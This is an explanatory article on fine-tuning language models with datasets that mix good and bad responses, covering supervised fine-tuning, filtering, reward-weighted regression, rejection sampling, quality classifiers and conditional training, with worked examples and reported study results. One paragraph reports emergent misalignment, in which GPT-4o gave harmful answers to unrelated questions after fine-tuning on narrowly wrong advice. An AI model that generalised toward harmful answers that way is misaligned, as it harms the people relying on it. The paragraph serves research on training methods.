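# Training language models on datasets that mix acceptable and unacceptable responses

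## What is a mixed dataset, and what goes wrong if a model imitates all of it?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection of prompts and responses, so that it answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation in the way they want. This collection is usually a mixed dataset, meaning that some responses are correct and polite while others contain errors, poor advice or insults. Whether a response counts as good or bad depends on a person's judgment, a fixed rule or the output of a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories. A negative example is a bad response used in training to show the model what to avoid.

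Developers often delete the bad responses. Many methods instead keep them so that the model can learn from them, which matters most where good responses are scarce or expensive.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Ambient LLMs* (Daras, Papachristou and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

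The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.36. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the responses in a dataset. It adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to maximize the average logarithm of the responses' probabilities, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. The negative of this average is the cross-entropy loss. Usually, only the tokens of the assistant's reply contribute to the updates, not those of the prompt, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training.

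This formula has no term for the quality of a response. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that SFT treats all its training data uniformly. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as the special case in which every recorded response earns a reward of exactly 1, so an insult earns the same reward as a correct proof.

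### Where mixed data come from, and what labels they carry

Logs of real conversations are one large source of mixed data. Wang and colleagues used about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, about 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. Companies that run chatbots also collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers.

Developers also produce mixed data on purpose, by sampling several solutions to a problem and checking them with a program. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance examination, developers sampled four solutions to each mathematics question and compared the final answers with the known ones. All four were wrong for 31,470 questions, and exactly one was right for 9,647. Such a check covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning passes.

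Some labels on these data carry more information than others. A thumbs down or a failed check is binary. Numerical labels are finer, and human raters may give them on a scale from 1 to 5. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored sentences by a classifier's estimate of the probability that they were toxic, and lines of Python code by the number of style violations per character. A developer can turn a score into a binary label by setting a threshold, but this discards the differences between scores on the same side of the threshold.

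A label by source records only which model or person wrote the response. It costs nothing but is unreliable for individual responses, since GPT-4 makes mistakes and GPT-3.5 often answers correctly. In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. This doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, because both may be wrong. All these labels usually apply to the whole response, so a solution with nineteen valid steps and one mistake gets the same "wrong" label as nonsense.

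### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a dataset contains many answers to one prompt, each a copy of one of three responses. Response A is sound and makes up 30% of the records, response B is plausible but wrong and makes up 60%, and response C is abusive and makes up 10%. This example treats each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens.

If the model gives the three responses the probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C), its average cross-entropy loss on the dataset is

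loss = −[0.3 ln p(A) + 0.6 ln p(B) + 0.1 ln p(C)].

When the probabilities come from a softmax, the slope of this loss with respect to a response's logit is the model's probability for the response minus the response's share of the data. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it raises the logit of every response whose probability is below its share and lowers the logit of every response whose probability is above it. Training stops changing the logits when the probabilities equal the shares, which are 30% for A, 60% for B and 10% for C, so the fine-tuned model gives a bad response 70% of the time.

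A model that began by giving each response a probability of one third would end up worse, with A down from 33% to 30% and B up from 33% to 60%. SFT would also make an already good model worse. A model that gave A 90%, B 8% and C 2% would have a loss of about 1.94 on the same records, compared with about 0.90 at the resting point, so further training would move its probabilities back towards the proportions in the data.

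Real training runs show the same tendency. In theory, a model that has copied its data has an entropy (its average uncertainty about what comes next) equal to its cross-entropy loss; in the example both are 0.90. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that this equality holds for OLMo 2, a family of open models, on the data each model was last trained on. An exact copy must satisfy the equality, but a model could satisfy it without being an exact copy. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured the average gap between its stated probabilities and its accuracy over seven tasks. SFT cut the gap from 0.163 to 0.034, as expected from a method that fits probabilities to frequencies.

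An obvious repair is to sample more cautiously. Dividing all logits by a number below 1, the temperature, concentrates the probability on the likeliest responses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model which imitates a mixture of experts can never earn more than the best of them if it samples from the learned distribution as it stands, because it reproduces their average. At a low temperature it acts more like a majority vote. They trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at a temperature of 0.001 both models played at a rating of about 1500. The vote helps when the experts' mistakes are scattered and their good moves coincide. In the three-response example the commonest response is the wrong one, and a lower temperature favours it:

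| Response | Share in the data | Probability after SFT | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| B, plausible but wrong | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| C, abusive | 10% | 10% | 2% |

Cautious sampling removes most of the abuse, but also a third of the sound answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments in which small models were trained on true and false answers in varying proportions, and the results also depended on whether the errors agreed with one another. When the false answers followed one coherent pattern, the models favored whichever kind of answer was more common. They preferred the true answer in 47.2% of test pairs when half the training data were true, and in 14.7% when 30% were. With random errors, they preferred the true answer in more than 50% of pairs even when only one training answer in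 ten was true. The paper warns that this may not show a preference for truth, since the random errors were divided among many different falsehoods.

### How far the example carries over to large models

The example assumes that training runs until the model matches the data. A short fine-tuning run on a capable model may stop well before that. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. Another model then graded its answers to 100 new questions in each domain. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. Because the test ran at temperature 0, pure imitation of a single recurring error would have made the model wrong nearly every time at 25% correct data. GPT-4o had scored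 between 96% and 100% before fine-tuning, and a likely explanation is that it kept much of what it knew through a single pass over the data.

The study is weak evidence on how much bad data a developer can tolerate. According to its abstract, 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade" performance in the domain, but according to its results section, the effect of the same amount is insignificant. The study also has no model fine-tuned on purely correct data. It uses the original GPT-4o as the 100% point, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

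The example understates the possible damage by confining it to one prompt. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on incorrect advice in a narrow field such as car maintenance. When correct and incorrect data were mixed, the extent of the change depended on the incorrect fraction, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm on average than obviously wrong advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found similar spillover from false but harmless facts, and it grew with the model's confidence that the answers in its training data were wrong. A developer who worried only about C, the abusive response, would overlook much of the danger in B.

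### Doing better than the records

With a mixed dataset, the task is to train a model to produce A more often than it appears in the data, using only the recorded responses and their labels. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the offline problem. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the best possible policy from a fixed dataset, without being able to try new actions and observe their rewards. They call whatever produced the data the behaviour policy, and name recorded dialogues as a natural source of data.

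In the example, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the behaviour policy is the 30/60/10 split. If A earns a reward of 1 and the two bad responses earn 0, a policy that always gives A earns 1. The behaviour policy earns 0.3 on average, and so does a model trained with SFT on the whole dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, SFT on the whole dataset is called behaviour cloning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that behaviour cloning assumes an expert made the dataset. On non-expert data, it often cannot outperform the behaviour policy, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

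Under this framing, the learner has rewards only for responses in the data, which causes two problems. If a fourth response would be better than A but never occurs in the data, the learner must guess its reward. If the data contain no good response to a question, as with the 31,470 questions that *Aryabhata*'s sampler could not solve, the learner can find out from the labels only which responses fail.

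The other difficulty is that a real response is a long series of choices, so mistakes can compound. One unusual token puts the model in a context unlike any in its training data, where further mistakes become more likely. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound for cloning that applies even when the examples are perfect. If the policy errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, compared with Hε when the learner can collect corrections to its own behaviour. For 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes compared with 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The three-response example doesn't show this problem because it treats a response as one choice.

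Five families of methods are meant to produce a model that responds better than the dataset it was trained on. Filtering removes responses below a quality threshold before SFT. A gentler variant, reward-weighted regression, keeps every response but weights each in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Conditional training puts a control token that marks quality before each response, then supplies the "good" token when people use the model. Reward conditioning replaces the token with a numerical score, so users can request a high score. Losses with a negative part, such as unlikelihood loss and direct preference optimization (DPO), lower the probability of bad responses, either outright or relative to better ones. Reward models learn from the labels to score new responses, and developers use the scores to train the policy or select among its outputs.

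### What it means to exploit a negative example

Researchers who claim to exploit bad responses may mean different things. The most modest is that the model avoids those responses. A model that never produces B or C meets this standard, even if it gained nothing else from seeing them.

A developer may also want the model to learn general skills from the bad responses. B could contain fluent prose, accurate facts and several correct steps before its mistake, and a model can learn from all of these. Korbak and colleagues argued for keeping undesirable text in the training data while steering the model away from imitating it, because heavy filtering damages a model's capabilities. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that sampling solutions and keeping only the correct ones throws away valuable data. How much skill the bad responses add depends on what the good ones already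 cover.

The most ambitious aim is for the model to learn the boundary between good and bad responses. B is more useful for this than C. C is abusive and differs from A in almost every word, so comparing the two gives little help with the next difficult question. B is a near-miss that closely resembles A, so comparing them can reveal the one step that determines whether the answer is good. Training only on copies of A would teach the model that step, but not which tempting alternative to reject.

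## When is it enough to throw away or down-weight the bad responses?

Filtering and reward-weighted regression change only how much each response contributes to the SFT loss. Filtering works well when the labels are reliable and the good responses still cover the kinds of prompts users will send.

### Filtering with a threshold

Filtering needs a score R for each response and a threshold t. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the loss for a response x to a prompt p as

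loss = −log π(x | p) if R(p, x) > t, and 0 otherwise,

where π(x | p) is the probability that the model assigns to x. Responses at or below the threshold add nothing to the loss. Training does not push them down directly, but they lose probability as the surviving responses gain it, since all the probabilities add up to one.

In the three-response example, suppose the sound response A has a reward of 1, the plausible but wrong response B has a reward of 0, and the abusive response C has a reward of −1. If we keep only responses with rewards above 0.5, only A remains, and a model that matches the remaining data always gives A. If we lower the threshold to −0.5, we remove only the abusive response. A third of the remaining records are then A and two thirds are B, so a model that matches them is wrong two times out of three.

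Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the scores in their data, then made several passes over the remaining text to keep the total amount of training constant. A percentile fixes how much data is kept but not how good it is. In the example, any filter that keeps more than 30% of the records must include some copies of B. A label by source can also serve as the score, but filtering on it may discard a lot of data. Keeping only the GPT-4 conversations in OpenChat's data would discard more than nine-tenths of the conversations.

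### Weighting by reward

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) replaces the cut-off with a sliding scale. It multiplies the SFT loss for each response by the exponential of its reward:

loss = −exp(R(p, x)/β) · log π(x | p).

β is positive and controls how strongly the reward affects the weight. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the method to control robot arms. They used an exponential because they wanted to treat rewards as if they were probabilities, which cannot be negative, and an exponential is positive for any reward.

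At β = 1, each copy of A has a weight of 2.72, each copy of B a weight of 1 and each copy of C a weight of 0.37. Multiplying these by the shares of 30%, 60% and 10% gives 0.82, 0.60 and 0.04. Training stops changing the model when its probabilities are in the same proportions, which works out at 56% for A, 41% for B and 3% for C. A smaller β favours A more strongly:

| Method | A, sound | B, plausible but wrong | C, abusive |
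|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all records | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| RWR, β = 1 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| RWR, β = 0.5 | 78% | 21% | under 1% |
| RWR, β = 0.25 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| Filtering, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a very large β, all the weights are nearly equal and RWR becomes ordinary SFT. As β approaches zero, RWR becomes a filter that keeps only the responses with the highest reward.

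Between these extremes, a model trained with RWR still imitates a mediocre response if it is common enough. The model's odds of giving A rather than B are A's share divided by B's share, multiplied by exp(1/β). If B were 100 times as common as A, a model trained at β = 0.5 would give A only about 7% of the time, even though each copy of A has 7.4 times the weight of a copy of B. The developer would have to lower β to about 0.2 to make A more likely than B. A hard filter avoids this problem because it gives every copy of B a weight of zero.

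Lowering β can also let a few high-scoring records dominate training. At β = 0.1, for example, each copy of A weighs about 22,000 times as much as a copy of B. If the scorer has overrated one of the high-scoring records, the model learns the mistake just as strongly. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, found that very large weights could make training unstable, so they capped the weights.

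### Subtracting a baseline

Peng and colleagues also showed where the exponential comes from. They looked for the policy that improves most on the behaviour policy, which produced the data, without moving too far from it. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The solution is

π*(x | p) = μ(x | p) · exp((R(p, x) − V(p))/β) / Z(p).

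Here μ is the behaviour policy, V(p) is the average reward it earns on the prompt, and Z(p) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A tighter limit on the divergence gives a larger β. In the example, RWR at β = 1 raises the average reward from 0.20 to 0.54, and no other policy equally close to the data earns more. Staying close to the data is useful when the rewards are uncertain, because it keeps the model from relying entirely on a few scores that may be wrong. The rewards in this example are certain, so staying close only preserves B.

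The formula also shows why neither filtering nor weighting can directly add a better answer, since a response with zero probability under μ still has zero probability after multiplying by any weight. However, a real language model may produce a good answer that is missing from the data, because what it learns from one prompt affects its responses to others.

Unlike RWR, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) subtracts a baseline, V(p), from each response's reward. The result is the response's advantage. In the example, the baseline is 0.2, so A has an advantage of 0.8, B of −0.2 and C of −1.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward shrinks all three weights by the same factor, so the probabilities are the same as under RWR.

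The baseline matters when there are many prompts. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, and that 90% of the recorded answers to an easy question are correct but only 10% of those to a hard question. At β = 1, RWR gives every correct answer a weight of 2.72. AWR gives a correct answer to the easy question a weight of exp(0.1), or 1.11, and a correct answer to the hard question more than twice that, exp(0.9), or 2.46.

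A model that could fit every prompt perfectly would reach the same probabilities with or without the baseline. Real models share their parameters among all prompts and stop training early, so the baseline affects the result by changing how much each prompt counts. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial, but their experiments trained simulated bodies to move. For text, Korbak and colleagues added an output layer to the language model to estimate the baseline at every token, which the developer must also train and tune.

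### Filtering the model's own samples

Developers can also filter responses that the model has just written. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they sample several responses to each prompt, check them, run SFT on the ones that pass and repeat with the improved model. *BRiTE* (2025) traces such methods to expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. For a mathematics problem, the hidden part is the reasoning that leads to the right answer. Sampling and checking supply examples of that reasoning, and SFT refits the model to them.

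If 30% of a model's responses to a problem are acceptable, a batch of four samples has a 76% chance of containing at least one acceptable response. Training on the acceptable responses then makes them more common in the next batch. If only 1% are acceptable, the chance falls to 4%, and most batches contain nothing to train on. Rejection sampling therefore improves a model fastest on problems it can already solve fairly often.

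The rule for keeping samples also matters. A developer who always keeps the best response in each batch of four will train on B in the 24% of batches that contain no A. A developer who keeps only responses that meet a fixed standard would discard those batches.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* how much this method loses by ignoring failures. They trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a collection of about 860,000 math problems with known answers. In each round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The comparison included two methods that learn only from correct solutions. RAFT is a standard form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and RAFT++ also corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the samples and limits the size of each update.

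The other methods learn from wrong solutions too. Reinforce gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of −1, so it raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. PPO adds a second network that estimates the expected reward. GRPO compares each solution with the others for the same problem, by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, with new samples in each round. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

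| Method | Learns from wrong solutions? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | not listed |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes, if the problem also has a correct solution | 56.4% | 28.5% |

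The best method that used failures beat RAFT++ by less than one percentage point on either model. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Reinforce, which used every failure, did worse than plain RAFT on the Llama model.

Xiong and colleagues then changed one part of Reinforce at a time, using the Llama model. The largest improvement came from dropping the problems on which all four solutions were wrong. GRPO in effect does this automatically, because when all four solutions are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and every advantage is zero. If one of the four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which is Reinforce without the problems whose solutions were all wrong or all correct, matched GRPO. In these experiments, failures were useful only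 alongside a success on the same problem.

Learning from successes alone had a drawback later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down. By then its entropy had fallen sharply, meaning that it kept producing similar solutions and found few new ones. GRPO kept more variety and eventually overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% on the Llama model, RAFT++ did better in the later rounds. This suggests that training on failures helped partly by preserving variety, which a developer may be able to do in other ways.

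A fixed dataset differs from this setting in two ways. The model doesn't search for new solutions during training, so a loss of variety can't slow the search, although it can still make the model's answers more uniform. The recorded failures may also come from other models or from people, and may not resemble the mistakes this model tends to make. The result is therefore good evidence for filtering when a developer can sample and check new responses, and weaker evidence when the developer has only old logs.

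### Training on a smaller dataset

Filtering the example dataset removes 70% of the records. It can also remove prompts altogether. The questions that *Aryabhata*'s sampler never solved would disappear from a filtered dataset, leaving it weighted towards easier ones. RWR would keep the unsolved questions but train the model to imitate wrong solutions to them, since there are no correct ones.

A developer who keeps 30% of the records must train on each one about 3.3 times to fill the same number of training steps. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar trade-off between filtering and repetition in pretraining. It compared RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, with DCLM-baseline, the 10% of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scored highest. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens.

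A model trained on one pass over fresh text from DCLM-baseline scored 0.550 on a combination of 22 tasks. Ten passes over a tenth as much text lowered the score to 0.489, but doubling the weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorization, raised it to 0.523. With this adjustment, ten passes over the filtered text gave better results than one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. Fang and colleagues warn that this advantage would probably disappear if data were much scarcer than computing power. In that case, a few passes over the larger collection would probably give better results.

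They also tried giving better documents more weight by copying them more often. When good text was plentiful, training on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1, and a graded scheme of up to four copies scored 46.0. When text was scarcer, a graded scheme of up to five copies scored 41.2, while using as many different documents as possible scored 40.4. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a hard filter is enough when plenty of good data remain and that grading becomes more useful as they run out.

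None of these experiments involved responses to prompts. Fang and colleagues used only general web text, and they note that code and mathematics may behave differently. A fine-tuning dataset may contain a few thousand responses rather than billions of tokens, and a model could memorize it in far fewer passes, so the figure of ten shouldn't guide fine-tuning. A developer can still use the same test to find out whether filtering helps, by comparing the filtered and unfiltered datasets at the same number of training steps.

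### What a quality classifier selects

How well filtering works depends on how accurately the data is scored. Rules and answer checkers have visible criteria, but a classifier learns its criteria from examples. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a 2021 finding that aggressive filtering made GPT-like models worse on many tasks because the classifier's scores were a poor proxy for the real objective. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), classifiers may also remove good text in dialects and colloquial language.

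Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what such classifiers choose in pretraining. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web text, then keep the web documents that it rates as most likely to come from the trusted collection. A perfect classifier of this kind would give a document the score

score = p(trusted) / (p(trusted) + p(web)),

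where the two terms are the document's probabilities in each collection. The ranking depends on their ratio. Suppose one document has a probability of 0.02 in the trusted collection and 0.001 in the web text, while another has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. The classifier prefers the first, with a ratio of 20 to 2, even though the second is five times as typical of the trusted collection. It rewards a document for being unlike ordinary web text as well as for resembling the trusted examples.

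Nait Saada and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. With most of the trusted collections, however, the models became worse at predicting the trusted text itself once filtering was strict enough, because the classifier was in effect filtering the trusted collection too. When they divided one trusted collection into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions on the highest-scoring part and made them much worse on the lowest-scoring part.

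In a further test, Nait Saada and colleagues needed a large high-quality set, so they built one from the top-scoring 20% of the web text. They then used it as the new reference for a second round of filtering and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the text from this second round scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the "high-quality" set. Because that set was itself filtered web text, the result shows only that a stricter filter beat a looser one. The test leaves open how either would compare with an equally large collection chosen by hand.

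In another experiment, which is closer to fine-tuning, they took a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it further on KnowledgePile, one of the trusted collections. Training on the highest-scoring tenth improved the model's answers to the science questions, but the same amount of training on the full collection did not. Filtering may therefore help even when a dataset looks clean.

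The ratio applies to responses as well. A classifier trained to separate GPT-4's answers from GPT-3.5's would give the highest scores to the answers least like GPT-3.5's. Those scores could depend more on length and layout than on correctness, so B could pass if it were well written. Before relying on such a filter, a developer should check its scores against answers known to be right or wrong.

### Removing bad text from pretraining

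Filtering may also make a model less able to recognize what it should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic.

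One of these was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, measured on prompts from a test called ToxiGen:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
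| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it worse at general text prediction, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised its loss only to 2.65, and still made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, whose loss was then 2.88. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the data.

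Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little toxic text stores the idea of toxicity mixed up with unrelated ideas, so suppressing one disturbs the others. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan data. However, the models trained on 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total. Extra text alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in toxicity after steering, but a control group with the same amount of additional clean text would have shown whether it does.

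This is an argument against removing all toxic text from pretraining, and it applies much less to filtering responses later. A model pretrained on abusive text keeps what it learned from that text when a developer deletes C from the fine-tuning data. Deleting B is harder to justify if it contains a mistake specific to the task, such as a plausible misreading of one company's refund policy. The model may never have seen that mistake before, in which case deleting B removes its only chance to learn that the answer is wrong.

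## What does a model learn when each response is labelled good or bad?

Conditional training keeps the bad responses that filtering would remove and labels the quality of every response in the model's input. This lets the model learn from the bad responses and still avoid producing bad responses when it is used.

### From a label to a control token

The developer first labels each response good or bad, using ratings, an automatic check or the response's source. Software then inserts a control token that stands for the label into the model's input, ahead of the response. The token can be a new symbol in the vocabulary or a few ordinary words, such as "a good answer". Training goes on as in SFT, over all the responses, with the loss

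loss = −log π(y | x, c).

From here on, x is the prompt, y is the response and c is the label. The loss still covers only the response, so the model does not learn to write the labels. When people use the trained model, the software adds the good token to every prompt.

The label has to come before the response because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A label at the end could not affect how the model writes the response, and the model would only learn to grade finished text. Some developers label smaller units, as Korbak and colleagues did with single sentences and lines of code.

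In the three-response example, every copy of the sound response A follows the good token, and every copy of the wrong response B and the abusive response C follows the bad token. The fine-tuned model can still write all three, but which one it writes now depends on the token.

### Why a perfect fit gives the same policy as filtering

Bayes' rule shows what the good token does to a model that matches its data exactly. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a record for prompt x contains response y and has a good label, and they must agree:

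p(y | x, good) · p(good | x) = p(good | x, y) · p(y | x).

The factor p(good | x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so

p(y | x, good) ∝ p(good | x, y) · p(y | x).

In words, take each response's share of the data, multiply it by the chance that the response gets a good label, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The table does this for a careful rater, who never makes a mistake, and for a careless one, who passes A 90% of the time and B 30% of the time:

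| Response | Share of the data | Careful rater: chance of a good label | Probability after the good token | Careless rater: chance of a good label | Probability after the good token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 30% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| B, plausible but wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| C, abusive | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering gives the same figures. If a developer keeps only the records the careful rater passed, all the remaining responses are A. The careless rater passes 27 copies of A and 18 of B out of every 100 records, so a model that matches those 45 records gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

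The bad responses make no difference here because the loss splits into two parts, 0.3 times the average loss on responses with a good label and 0.7 times the average loss on those with a bad label. If the model used separate parameters for the two labels, the second part would change only what the model writes after the bad token, so the developer would use 70% of the training on behaviour that nobody will request.

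The equivalence does not hold for a prompt with no good response. For such a prompt, p(good | x) is zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A filtered dataset omits the prompt. In either case, the model can produce a good response only by generalizing from other prompts.

Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from the parameters that real models share between good and bad responses. The sound parts of B train some of the same parameters that the model needs to write A. But because of this sharing, the model may not separate the labels completely. Suppose the token has no effect one time in ten, and the model then responds as if it had trained without labels. It would give A 93% of the time, B 6% and C 1%, whereas a filtered model would always give A. This leakage of labelled bad behaviour into ordinary use can be serious.

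If shared parameters explain the benefit, bad responses should help most when good ones are scarce, and should help somewhat even without labels. The wording of the labels should hardly matter as long as the two labels differ. Bad responses that show little skill should do harm, even when labelled.

### OpenChat: labels that name the source

The OpenChat experiments directly compare labelling with filtering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, Meta's open model, on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4 and 64,000 with GPT-3.5. They had no ratings for individual responses, so they used the source as the label. They put "GPT4" before the words that mark the user's and the assistant's turns in the GPT-4 conversations, and "GPT3" in the others. They also gave each GPT-4 conversation a weight of 1 in the loss and each GPT-3.5 conversation a weight of 0.1. When they used the trained model,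 they put the "GPT4" label in every conversation.

They derived this method from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which rewards good responses but charges the policy for moving away from a reference. The policy should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_c),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses. The reward r is 1 for every response from GPT-4 and a smaller constant, α, for every response from GPT-3.5. The usual reference is the pretrained model. Wang and colleagues instead used π_c, the distribution of the recorded responses with label c, because they expected even GPT-3.5's answers to be better than those of the pretrained model. The best policy is

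π*(y | x, c) = π_c(y | x, c) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x, c),

which is the formula behind reward-weighted regression, now applied separately to each label. Z(x, c) again makes the probabilities add up to one.

Since the reward is constant within each class, exp(r/β) is the same for all responses with the same label, so it cancels between the numerator and Z, leaving π* = π_c. The best policy for each label therefore imitates the responses with that label. In a model that fits perfectly, the weights of 1 and 0.1 would have no effect, and the GPT-4 template would give the same results as training on GPT-4's conversations alone.

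In a real model, the weights affect how much each source influences the shared parameters. If we count conversations and ignore their length, GPT-4's 6,000 conversations have a total weight of 6,000, and GPT-3.5's 64,000 have a total weight of 6,400. The weighting raises GPT-4's share of the total from about 9% to about 48%.

Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time and compared the results with ordinary SFT. In each test, a language model judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The scores are win rates, with a tie counting as half a win:

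| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| SFT on all conversations | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4 conversations | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

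Adding labels to SFT on all the conversations raised the average by 21.3 points without any new data. The labelled model beat the filtered model, trained only on GPT-4's conversations, by about 6 points without weights and about 9 with them. Wang and colleagues list the filtered model's average as 64.5, but its three scores average 67.9. Weights without labels did worse than filtering. The extra gain from adding weights to labels is less certain because it comes almost entirely from the two smaller tests. One of them, MT-bench, has only 80 multi-turn questions.

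The full method's advantage over filtering varied by benchmark. The two models were almost level on Vicuna-bench and less than four points apart on AlpacaEval, but the full method led by 24 points on MT-bench, which includes mathematics, coding and questions that depend on earlier turns. There were about ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations as there were conversations in the filtered set, and they may have included useful practice for these tasks. They may also have lengthened the training. The full method made five passes over 70,000 conversations, and five passes over 6,000 would be less than a tenth as much training. Training a filtered model for the same number of steps would show how much of the gap is due to training length.

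The finished model responds to its labels, since its performance fell substantially when Wang and colleagues switched it to the GPT-3.5 template. Repeating the label in every turn worked about equally well whether it came before both speakers or only before the assistant, but a single label at the start of the conversation worked much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that an early label has less effect on the model as the conversation grows longer.

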